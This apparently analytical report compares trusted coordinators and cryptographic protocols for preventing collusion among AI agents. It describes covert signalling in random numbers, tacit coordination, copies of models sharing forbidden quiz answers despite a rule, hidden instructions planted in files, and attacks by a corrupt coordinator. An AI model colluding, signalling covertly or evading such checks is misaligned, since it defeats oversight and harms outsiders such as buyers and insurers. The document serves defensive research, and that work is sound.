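Dodis and colleagues replace the mediator with a short exchange of encrypted messages. The encryption they use lets anyone re-randomise a message, which means turning it into a new encrypted message with the same content, without having the key or reading the message. Agents A and B both start with the list of three outcomes.

1. A shuffles the list, encrypts each agent's instructions separately and sends everything to B.
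2. B picks a row at random, re-randomises A's instruction from that row and sends it back.
3. A decrypts its instruction but can't tell which row it came from.
4. A reveals all of B's instructions in their shuffled order, and B reads the one in the row it picked.

If B's instruction is to hold back, two of the three rows match that instruction, so B learns no more about A's instruction than it would have from a mediator. Zero-knowledge proofs show that A encrypted the right list and that B's reply came from it.

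The proofs can expose a cheat but can't control what it does next, so the other agent has to punish it in the game itself. Here it does so by running at full speed, which leaves the cheat with at most 1 point. The threat is believable because the punisher earns 5 once the cheat gives way. In other games, punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher, so the threat may be empty. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013) prove in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that for some two-player games, every protocol that replaces the mediator depends on empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* offers a version of the exchange that avoids them in some cases.

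Colluders can use the method too. Two suppliers dividing up a series of tenders could draw lots this way without a ringleader, provided each gained more by accepting the result than by breaking the deal.

### Larger groups and coalitions

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) extends the idea to n agents. Up to k of them may form a coalition and deviate if any member gains by it. Up to t others may do anything, because they are broken, malicious or have unknown goals. Engineers call such unrestricted failures Byzantine faults. An arrangement is (k, t)-robust if no member of the coalition can gain by deviating, whatever the t agents do, and if those t agents can't make the rest worse off.

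The agents replace the mediator by splitting secrets into shares and calculating with the shares. To split a secret, a dealer chooses a random polynomial f with f(0) equal to the secret, and gives agent i the value f(i). If any two shares should be enough to recover the secret, f is a straight line. For example, if f(x) = 7 + 3x, the secret is 7, agent 1 gets 10, and agent 2 gets 13. Together they can find the line through their two points and recover 7. Neither agent can determine the secret alone, because a line through its one point could give any value at x = 0.

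In general, suppose n agents each hold one share of a secret, and m shares are needed to recover it. A coalition of k agents must not be able to recover the secret alone, so m must be greater than k. The honest agents must also be able to recover it when the coalition submits false shares, which standard error correction makes possible if m is at most n − 2k. Both conditions can hold only if n > 3k. With ten agents and a coalition of three, m = 4 is the only value that works. With a coalition of four, no value works, because m would have to be at least 5 and at most 2.

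Other techniques can withstand larger coalitions. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) improved some of the 2006 thresholds and gave the complete set below. Every row assumes private channels between the agents. The last three columns apply the thresholds to ten agents.

| Condition | What else the agents need | Largest k if t = 0 | If t = 1 | If t = 2 |
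|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| n > 2k + 3t | A punishment and known payoffs | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast to everyone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a trusted register of public keys | 9 | 8 | 7 |

With one faulty agent among the ten, cryptography raises the largest tolerable coalition from two agents to six, and a trusted register raises it to eight. In the last three rows, a coalition might still gain by deviating, but the designers can make that gain as small as they like. If a threshold condition fails, there is at least one game in which the agents can't replace the mediator by that method, though they may still be able to in other games.

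A protocol can tolerate nine colluders out of ten agents, but the agents then need all ten shares to recover a result. Any agent could therefore wait for the others' shares, withhold its own and be the only one to learn the result. Abraham and colleagues prevent this by having the agents exchange shares over many rounds, most of which may be fake. Each round is real with probability α, and nobody can tell whether a round is real until all the shares are in. If an agent withholds its share, the others stop for good.

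Suppose an agent gains 6 if everyone learns the result, 10 if only it does, and nothing if nobody does. Withholding a share gains it 10α on average, so it gains nothing extra by withholding as long as α is at most 0.6. When α is 0.5, the agents need two rounds on average. But the designers have to know the agents' approximate payoffs, and Rose and colleagues pointed out that language models may not have coherent ones.

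### What the theorems leave out

A protocol that replaces a mediator has the same limits as the mediator. A cartel that agrees on its sealed bids beforehand can fool an honest auctioneer, and it would also fool a protocol that perfectly replaced the auctioneer. The theorems also only cover protecting participants from each other, so they don't guarantee that outsiders are protected. For example, if all ten agents are sellers, a protocol that holds them to an agreed price doesn't help the buyers.

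Choosing k is also hard. A coalition of nine out of ten agents is an extreme case for these thresholds, but ten copies of one model may all have the same reason to deviate. Nearly all the agents already on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. If all ten agents could collude, k would be 10 and no row of the table would apply.

The 2006 results are also limited in practice because they assume that all the agents send their messages synchronously and that they are preparing for a game in which each agent moves once, all at the same time. Abraham and colleagues also concede that a protocol with a key register moves the trust from the mediator to whoever runs the register, but they argue that people who want to work together may still find a register easier to trust than a mediator.

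### Hidden signals in random numbers

Replacing a mediator with a cryptographic protocol can make collusion easier. Secure protocols need random numbers, such as the one that conceals each sealed bid. An agent is supposed to choose that number at random, but it could choose one that sends a message to a partner. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) point out in *Collusion-Free Protocols* that such hidden messages are provably impossible to detect once there is enough randomness to hide them in.

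*Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) describes American radio spectrum auctions in which bidders signalled to each other and divided the licences at low prices, despite rules against explicit collusion. An ordinary secure protocol would remove the need to trust the auctioneer but could give the bidders a new way to signal.

Since nobody can detect the signals, Lepinski and colleagues remove the opportunity to send them. Their main example is poker, where software handles each player's cryptography. All random choices take place before the deal. Players can hide messages in them, but they have no cards to talk about yet, and they could have agreed on the same things before sitting down. Once play begins, each move has only one valid message, so a player can decide whether to raise or fold, but not how its software expresses that decision. If any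 other message appears, the honest players stop the game.

This works only if no player knows a partner's secret key, because a player who did could read extra information from the proofs. So just before the deal, the players give each other random strings in sealed paper envelopes, and each player's key depends on the strings received. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone opens one, so that no player can copy a received string into an envelope for a partner.

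Lepinski and colleagues prove that some private physical channel like this is unavoidable if all other communication is public. Their method also requires public moves. It works for poker if players announce which cards they are replacing, but no such protocol exists if they announce only how many. The method doesn't prevent signals outside the protocol, such as a cough or a well-timed pause, or signals in the moves themselves.

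### A mediator that scrambles messages

Paper envelopes don't work for agents that are far apart. Alwen and colleagues instead send every message through a mediator that adds its own randomness, which removes any hidden signal.

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder would send the mediator a commitment to its bid. The mediator would seal that commitment inside a second one, using its own random number, and pass only the outer commitment to the other bidders. To open the bids, the mediator would announce each one with a zero-knowledge proof that it was the bid inside both commitments. So the other bidders would never see a random number that a colluder had chosen.

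A colluder could still signal by quitting at a particular moment. In a protocol with 1,024 rounds, the choice of round can carry 10 bits of information. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) reduced this to a single bit. If an agent quits, the mediator keeps sending dummy commitments that look like real ones, and the others learn only at the end that somebody quit, not who or when. The 2009 protocol works for any calculation by any number of agents, while the 2008 paper covered only commitments and zero-knowledge proofs between two parties.

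If the mediator is corrupt, it can pass messages between colluders, so the protocol no longer protects against hidden signals. The mediator still can't read the honest agents' private inputs or falsify the result. It can only stop the calculation or withhold results. These guarantees need either a trusted register of keys or a mediator that behaves honestly while the agents exchange keys. Otherwise, a corrupt mediator could split the agents into groups and run a separate calculation with each.

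The agents must also be able to communicate only through the mediator. In an auction Alwen and colleagues give as an example, the Israeli health fund Maccabi put insurance companies in separate rooms and searched the participants for phones, and an auctioneer walked from room to room to collect bids. A server could do the auctioneer's job, but somebody would still have to keep the bidders apart, which OpenAI failed to do with its agents.

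### Agents that write free text

Language-model agents could take part in these protocols if their moves had a fixed format. The model would choose a bid and ordinary software would do the cryptography, as the poker players' software does. The bid could still carry a signal, but it could also do so under an honest human auctioneer.

The method doesn't work for free text, which most agents use to do their work. A mediator can swap one version of an encrypted message for another without reading it because an enormous number of versions have exactly the same content. Since sentences lack such interchangeable versions, the mediator could ask another model to paraphrase them, but that model would have to read them and might change their meaning. Even after paraphrasing, the agent's choice of which facts to mention could carry a signal, and removing that choice would make the message much less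 useful.

Free text also limits what a protocol can replace. In the insurance example, a protocol could draw reviewers at random and pick the claims to reopen, because both are precise calculations. It couldn't decide whether a reviewer had been careless about a flood claim.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted party for problems that need this sort of judgement. The set-up, called a trusted capable model environment, restricts the model's inputs and outputs, controls where information can flow, and keeps no memory between tasks. Suppose two insurers suspect that a customer has claimed twice for the same accident. The model could read both files and answer only "yes" or "no", so neither insurer would see the other's records.

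No theorem guarantees that the answer is right, and neither would an attestation or a proof of inference. One insurer could hide instructions in its file, a trick that worked on several models in Microsoft's simulated market. A one-word answer limits how much private information can leak, but it doesn't prevent a wrong verdict. If the trusted model is a copy of the agents it supervises, it may make the same mistakes.

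### Coordination without a message

Copies of a model can also make the same choice without communicating. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but can't contact each other might both go to the main station at noon. Economists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point or focal point.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested how well more than 20 models find these points. They measure coordination by the chance that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. Suppose ten agents choose between four options, and seven pick one, two pick another and one picks a third. The chance that two of them match is

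(7 × 6 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9) = 0.49,

compared with 0.25 if they all chose at random. The models often did as well as people or better, although they did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups. Longer reasoning didn't help.

Those models weren't breaking any rule. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of a model would use the same ability to cheat. The copies took a four-question quiz, each with the answers to only two questions. They could all write on a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could read another's page only by guessing its exact title. The instructions prohibited sharing answers or using shared ones, and didn't mention that the other players were copies of the same model. The answers were random numbers, so a copy couldn't have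 learned them in training.

The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on another copy's page and used it. Averaged over five models, this happened in 17% of cases with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. In a larger group, it is more likely that another copy has posted the answer under the title a copy tries. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, mainly because some models posted the forbidden answers much more often than others.

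Whether agents collude depends on their willingness to break the rule as well as on how alike they think. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never cheated when the rule was in place. When the researchers removed it, the copies settled on one page title and shared answers in 55% of cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever shared answers, even without the rule.

A mediator that controlled every link could have stopped this exchange, because the copies still had to pass the answers through the wiki. A mediator would have nothing to intercept if the harm came from the agents' choices alone, as when two sellers arrive at the same high price without communicating. The definitions of a collusion-free protocol allow players to agree on a plan before the game starts. Copies of a model start with something close to a shared plan without having agreed to one.

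An operator could make the copies' choices less alike by mixing models. When Tan and colleagues combined Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, the group cheated less than the two models' separate rates would suggest, because each model favoured different titles. But copies of each model still found one another. An operator could also show each agent the same options in a different order. Aharon and colleagues noticed that GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option. If each agent saw a different option first, that habit would no longer lead them to the same choice, though neither study tried reordering as a defence.

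## How do the two safeguards compare on cost, protection and failure?

The closest measured comparison comes from two studies at Northeastern University. One built a trusted coordinator that uses cryptography to control which agents can contact each other. The other corrupted that coordinator and measured the overhead of relying less on its honesty.

### A coordinator that hands out keys

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) puts a central service called the Provider in charge of introducing agents to each other. A user joins by passing an identity check by an outside service, then registers each agent with its address, public keys, a batch of signed one-time keys and a contact policy. The policy lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each caller can have. In the paper's example, calendar agents at one company get 10 keys each, but Alice's gets 15 because the most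 specific rule applies.

Suppose agent B wants to talk to agent A.

1. B asks the Provider for A's details.
2. The Provider checks A's policy. If B has keys left, it sends A's address and one of A's one-time keys.
3. B checks that A's user signed both, then contacts A directly.
4. The two agents use the one-time key to compute a shared secret. With it, A encrypts a token for B that has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
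5. B attaches the token to every request and returns to the Provider when it runs out.

SAGA combines the two safeguards. The Provider controls which agents can contact each other, but it doesn't see their conversations, and the users' signatures stop it from inventing keys. However, in the version that Syros and colleagues tested, the Provider also ran the authority that certifies everyone's keys, so a dishonest Provider could get around the signatures.

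SAGA blocked seven of eight simulated attacks by agents, including the use of stolen tokens and false identities. In the eighth, the malicious agent held a valid token and could communicate until the token expired. On three office tasks, SAGA added less than 0.6% to the total time, because the agents spent nearly all of that time waiting for their language models.

### What a corrupt Provider can do

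All of this assumes that the Provider follows its own rules. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, dropped that assumption and carried out 16 successful attacks from inside the Provider. Several would be useful to colluding agents or their owners. A corrupt Provider can:

- skip the identity check, so that nobody can trace an agent to a person
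- let an agent contact others whose policies forbid it
- give an agent all of another's one-time keys at once, so that it never has to ask again
- confirm that it has removed an agent while leaving it active
- cut off an honest agent by deleting its keys.

Two of the attacks steal private data. Operators can replace the corrupted software, but they can't recall a leaked password.

Running the Provider on several computers doesn't solve the problem by itself. In ordinary replication, one computer leads and the rest copy its records. This protects against breakdowns, but not if the lead computer sends out false records.

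### The price of trusting it less

Laws and colleagues compare four remedies. The strongest is Byzantine consensus, in which the computers vote on every change. It needs 3f + 1 computers to tolerate f that send false messages, while ordinary replication needs 2f + 1 to survive f breakdowns, so that a majority still works.

With four computers and one liar, each decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of them honest, so the system can't approve two conflicting records. With three computers, the system would have to proceed on two votes in case the third was down, and two groups of two might share only the liar. The system needs seven computers instead of five to tolerate two liars, and ten instead of seven to tolerate three.

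The other remedies keep ordinary replication for some or all of the system. In monitoring, a separate program compares every request with the resulting change in the database. In auditing, users send test requests whose correct answers they already know. The hybrid uses consensus for the most sensitive agents and monitoring for the rest.

| Version | Throughput compared with SAGA | Delay per introduction | Computers needed to survive one fault |
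|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 100% | 0.32 seconds | 3 |
| Monitoring | about 95% | 0.33 seconds | 3 |
| Auditing | about 85% | 0.34 seconds | 3 |
| Consensus | about 1% | 2.45 seconds | 4 |
| Hybrid, one part in ten on consensus | depends on the mix | 0.63 seconds on average | 4 for that part, 3 for each other part |

Whether consensus is practical depends on how many agents need introductions. For one pair of agents, the delay is tolerable. When two agents scheduled a meeting, their models ran for 8.3 seconds, and consensus would lengthen the whole task from 9.2 to 11.4 seconds, or by 23%. For a blog post, the models ran for 34 seconds, and consensus would add 6% to the total time. But if a marketplace's Provider could make 10,000 introductions a minute, consensus would reduce that to about 100.

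These shares will grow if models keep getting faster. In the original SAGA tests, the models needed 50 seconds to schedule a meeting.

Consensus could slow the system more or less than the table suggests. Laws and colleagues used different database software for the two versions, which may explain part of the gap in throughput. But they measured consensus only for the database, not for the part of the Provider that decides who may talk to whom, and they assumed that all the database computers shared a local network. Computers belonging to independent organisations in different cities would take longer to agree.

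Slow introductions also give operators a reason to loosen another protection, the limit on how many requests each token covers. Suppose B has to send A 100 requests. If each token covers 10, B needs 10 introductions, which take about 3 seconds in total with SAGA and 25 with consensus. An operator could cut the 25 seconds to 2.5 by letting a token cover all 100 requests. But an agent that misbehaved on its first request could then send 99 more before it had to return to the Provider, unless A refused them.

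The hybrid involves a similar choice. Its average wait is low only because nine-tenths of the system has weaker protection, and agents on the consensus part still wait at least 2.45 seconds.

### How quickly audits catch a dishonest Provider

An auditor behaves like an ordinary user. For example, it registers two agents whose policies forbid contact and then tries to connect them. If the Provider allows the connection, it has failed to enforce those policies.

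In the experiment, the auditor made four checks every 15 seconds. Three of them could detect the attacks that Laws and colleagues were running, which makes 12 effective checks a minute. If the Provider corrupts a share α of all requests, and the auditor recognises every corrupted answer, the chance of catching it within n checks is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

A Provider that corrupts 30% of requests has a 99% chance of being caught within a minute (1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 0.986). If it corrupts 1%, the chance is only 11% (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114), and the auditor needs about 38 minutes to reach 99%. Because the chance of detection grows over time, the Provider could corrupt no more than about one request in 164,000 if it wanted to keep its risk of exposure over a day below 10%.

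This arithmetic holds only if the Provider cheats at random. The experiment's Provider attacked all users alike, but a bribed one would have a specific task, such as readmitting one banned seller, and could treat everyone else correctly, including the auditor. α would then be zero for the auditor, and no number of checks would detect the cheating.

Monitoring is better suited to targeted cheating because it examines every request. In the test, it detected every attack after a short delay. But the monitor needs to read decrypted traffic and the database's disk, and users have to trust whoever runs it. Laws et al. have the cloud operator run it. Audits are the only one of these tools that users can run themselves, which matters if the operator is dishonest.

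Consensus and auditing don't prevent leaks either, since a computer can follow every rule and still copy the data it stores. Consensus may even make leaks more likely, because one more computer holds the data.

### Colluders who obey the protocol

These experiments test dishonest infrastructure. They don't test agents that collude while following the protocol.

Suppose the insurer puts its two claims agents on SAGA. Both are registered, their policies allow them to contact each other, and their tokens are valid. One writes, "I'll pass yours if you pass mine." The Provider never sees the message because the agents communicate directly over an encrypted connection. Even an honest Provider would have allowed the contact, and so would four computers voting on it.

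Two of the transcripts that Laws and colleagues publish illustrate this. In one, a malicious agent asks for a colleague's travel expenses and also requests his bank account number "for reimbursement", which his agent supplies. In the other, two agents prepare an ordinary expense report for a conference trip. The claim includes a Netflix renewal and $80 headphones, and neither agent objects before one says it is sending the total to the personnel department. Those two agents weren't colluding, but colluding agents could produce the same report, and the Provider's records would still be in order.

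No published study appears to have tested a trusted coordinator and cryptographic checks against the same collusion. *Institutional AI* measured how far a coordinator reduced market division, but did not compare it with a cryptographic safeguard. The closest attempt is Tailor's *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026), which compared messages that needed a proof of compliance with messages that were only audited. It found that full proofs took a median of 27.5 seconds a turn. The published evidence therefore doesn't show which safeguard prevents more collusion for the same money.

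The auditing method could be adapted to colluding agents, though. An insurer could plant invented claims with obvious errors in the agents' work and count how many they approve. If an honest reviewer misses one error in ten, it will approve about 1 of 12 planted claims, while a pair that approves everything will pass all 12. The insurer wouldn't have to find or interpret a deal between the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend planting errors this way to test human overseers. As when auditing a dishonest Provider, the test works only if the agents can't tell the planted claims from real ones.

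### Who could run a coordinator?

The choice of safeguard also depends on whether anyone has the authority to coordinate. In a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the rules that all the agents share.

In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. It can run the coordinator itself, read logs, change the software and shut agents down. Consensus adds little protection against the organisation, because it owns all the voting computers. Monitoring costs much less and protects the organisation against a single compromised machine. OpenAI had these powers over its test agents and still failed to stop them, so they don't help an operator that fails to recognise what its agents are doing. If the organisation profits from the collusion, outsiders need evidence the organisation can't alter, such as a log whose root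 hash a regulator holds.

An organisation can leave this tier without noticing. If policyholders start using their own agents to submit claims, the insurer no longer governs every agent in the system.

The second tier is a federation, in which several organisations accept common rules. A marketplace could run the coordinator, or the members could run it together. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion usually benefits the organisations whose agents collude, so the rules have to make monitoring compulsory. The marketplace may also have a conflict of interest, because higher prices can increase its income if it takes a percentage of each sale.

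Consensus makes the most sense here, because different organisations can own the voting computers. Its guarantee depends on who those organisations are. If four competing sellers each own one computer, the system tolerates one dishonest seller, but all four gain from a high price. To be safe against three sellers acting together, the federation would need ten computers, with the other seven owned by buyers, regulators or others who don't share the sellers' interest. Even then, the votes would only guarantee that the records were kept and the rules applied correctly, and nobody could tell from them whether the prices were too high.

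In the third tier, open environments, nobody has the authority to run a coordinator for everyone. A platform can govern its own visitors, but colluders can go elsewhere, as the agents on the German wiki did. Strangers can check a cryptographic signature without a common authority, but the signature is informative only if someone reliable has established whose key it is. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for agents' credentials are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically.

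Without such an issuer, one person can pose as many. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Credentials are also hard to revoke, because no central service can notify everyone who might rely on them. Short expiry times help, but they are awkward for agents that run for months.

Connections between agents and tools often lack basic checks. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) examines the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An agent's software picks a tool server by its name and description, without cryptographic evidence of who runs it. A malicious server can therefore register under a name that resembles a trusted server's name.

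An organisation entering an open environment can still protect itself by limiting what its agent may do and treating every stranger as a possible adversary. These measures reduce the harm colluders can do to the organisation but don't stop them from colluding against others.

### Designs that use both

Designs that combine the two safeguards mostly use cryptography to check the coordinator's work, as Xia and colleagues do with payments. Reid and colleagues suggest that, in a federation, each organisation sign the log of its own agents' actions and a shared system join the logs.

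*CoordX Types* (2026) goes further in removing the coordinator from routine checks. Agents sign their entries, and every party checks the signatures and applies the rules itself. The paper contrasts this with LLM-X, where a gateway checks each message's format and a separate engine applies the rules for choosing between offers, so the receiver has to trust both. CoordX's approach removes a point of failure, but it also means nobody can notice a suspicious pattern across many deals unless the parties appoint someone to look.

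*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes another combination, BlockA2A, which uses decentralised identities, smart contracts and logs anchored to a blockchain to trace agents and revoke their access. The survey still lists secure coordination at scale as an open problem when operators can't assume trusted agents or tightly controlled channels.

Having several language models vote on whether an approval was careless would replicate the coordinator's judgement, but without the guarantee that consensus gives for its records. That guarantee depends on a limit to how many voters fail at once, and language models can make the same mistakes. Suppose four models each miss a bad claim 10% of the time, and the insurer pays when three approve. If their mistakes are independent, about 0.4% of bad claims get through. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% do. Real models are somewhere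 in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Reid and colleagues cite, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A sensible design would therefore use cryptography to establish who acted, when and under which permission, and a coordinator that outsiders can audit to judge whether the conduct was harmful. Nobody has yet shown how much collusion this combination would prevent.

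### Threats and safeguards

In the table below, "measured" means that an experiment tested the safeguard against that threat. "Reasoned" means that the entry follows from the design, a proof or related evidence. For the bottom three threats, every measured result concerns a coordinator, partly because signatures and proofs can do little to show whether a price is fair or a review was careful. Another reason is a lack of experiments, so the table may overstate the coordinator's advantage.

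| Threat | Trusted coordinator | Cryptographic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | **Measured:** SAGA's Provider refused an agent that tried to register copies of itself. | **Measured:** agents rejected borrowed signatures and stolen tokens. **Reasoned:** one owner can still hold many valid keys. |
| Altered records | **Reasoned:** the coordinator can keep its own copy, but it could alter that copy too. | **Reasoned:** hashes expose later changes if an outsider holds the root, but not entries that were false from the start. |
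| Corrupt coordinator | **Measured:** all 16 attacks from inside the Provider worked. In a separate test, outside monitoring detected every attack. | **Reasoned:** consensus among 3f + 1 computers withstands f corrupt ones, but doesn't stop them from leaking data. |
| Unsanctioned channel | **Measured:** exposing a private channel greatly weakened the coalition using it. **Reasoned:** a coordinator can't act on a channel it doesn't know about. | **Reasoned:** signatures identify senders only where the channel requires them. |
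| Tacit price-fixing | **Measured:** notices and fines cut severe market division from 50% to 6% of runs, in a market where the coordinator saw everything. | **Reasoned:** high prices pass every check. A price cap tied to signed invoices could limit the harm. |
| Mutual approval of bad work | **Measured:** a penalty with an audit message sharply reduced joint approval of unverified work in one model, but had much less effect on two others. | **Reasoned:** a proof can show that a model received the whole file, but not that it examined the file properly. |
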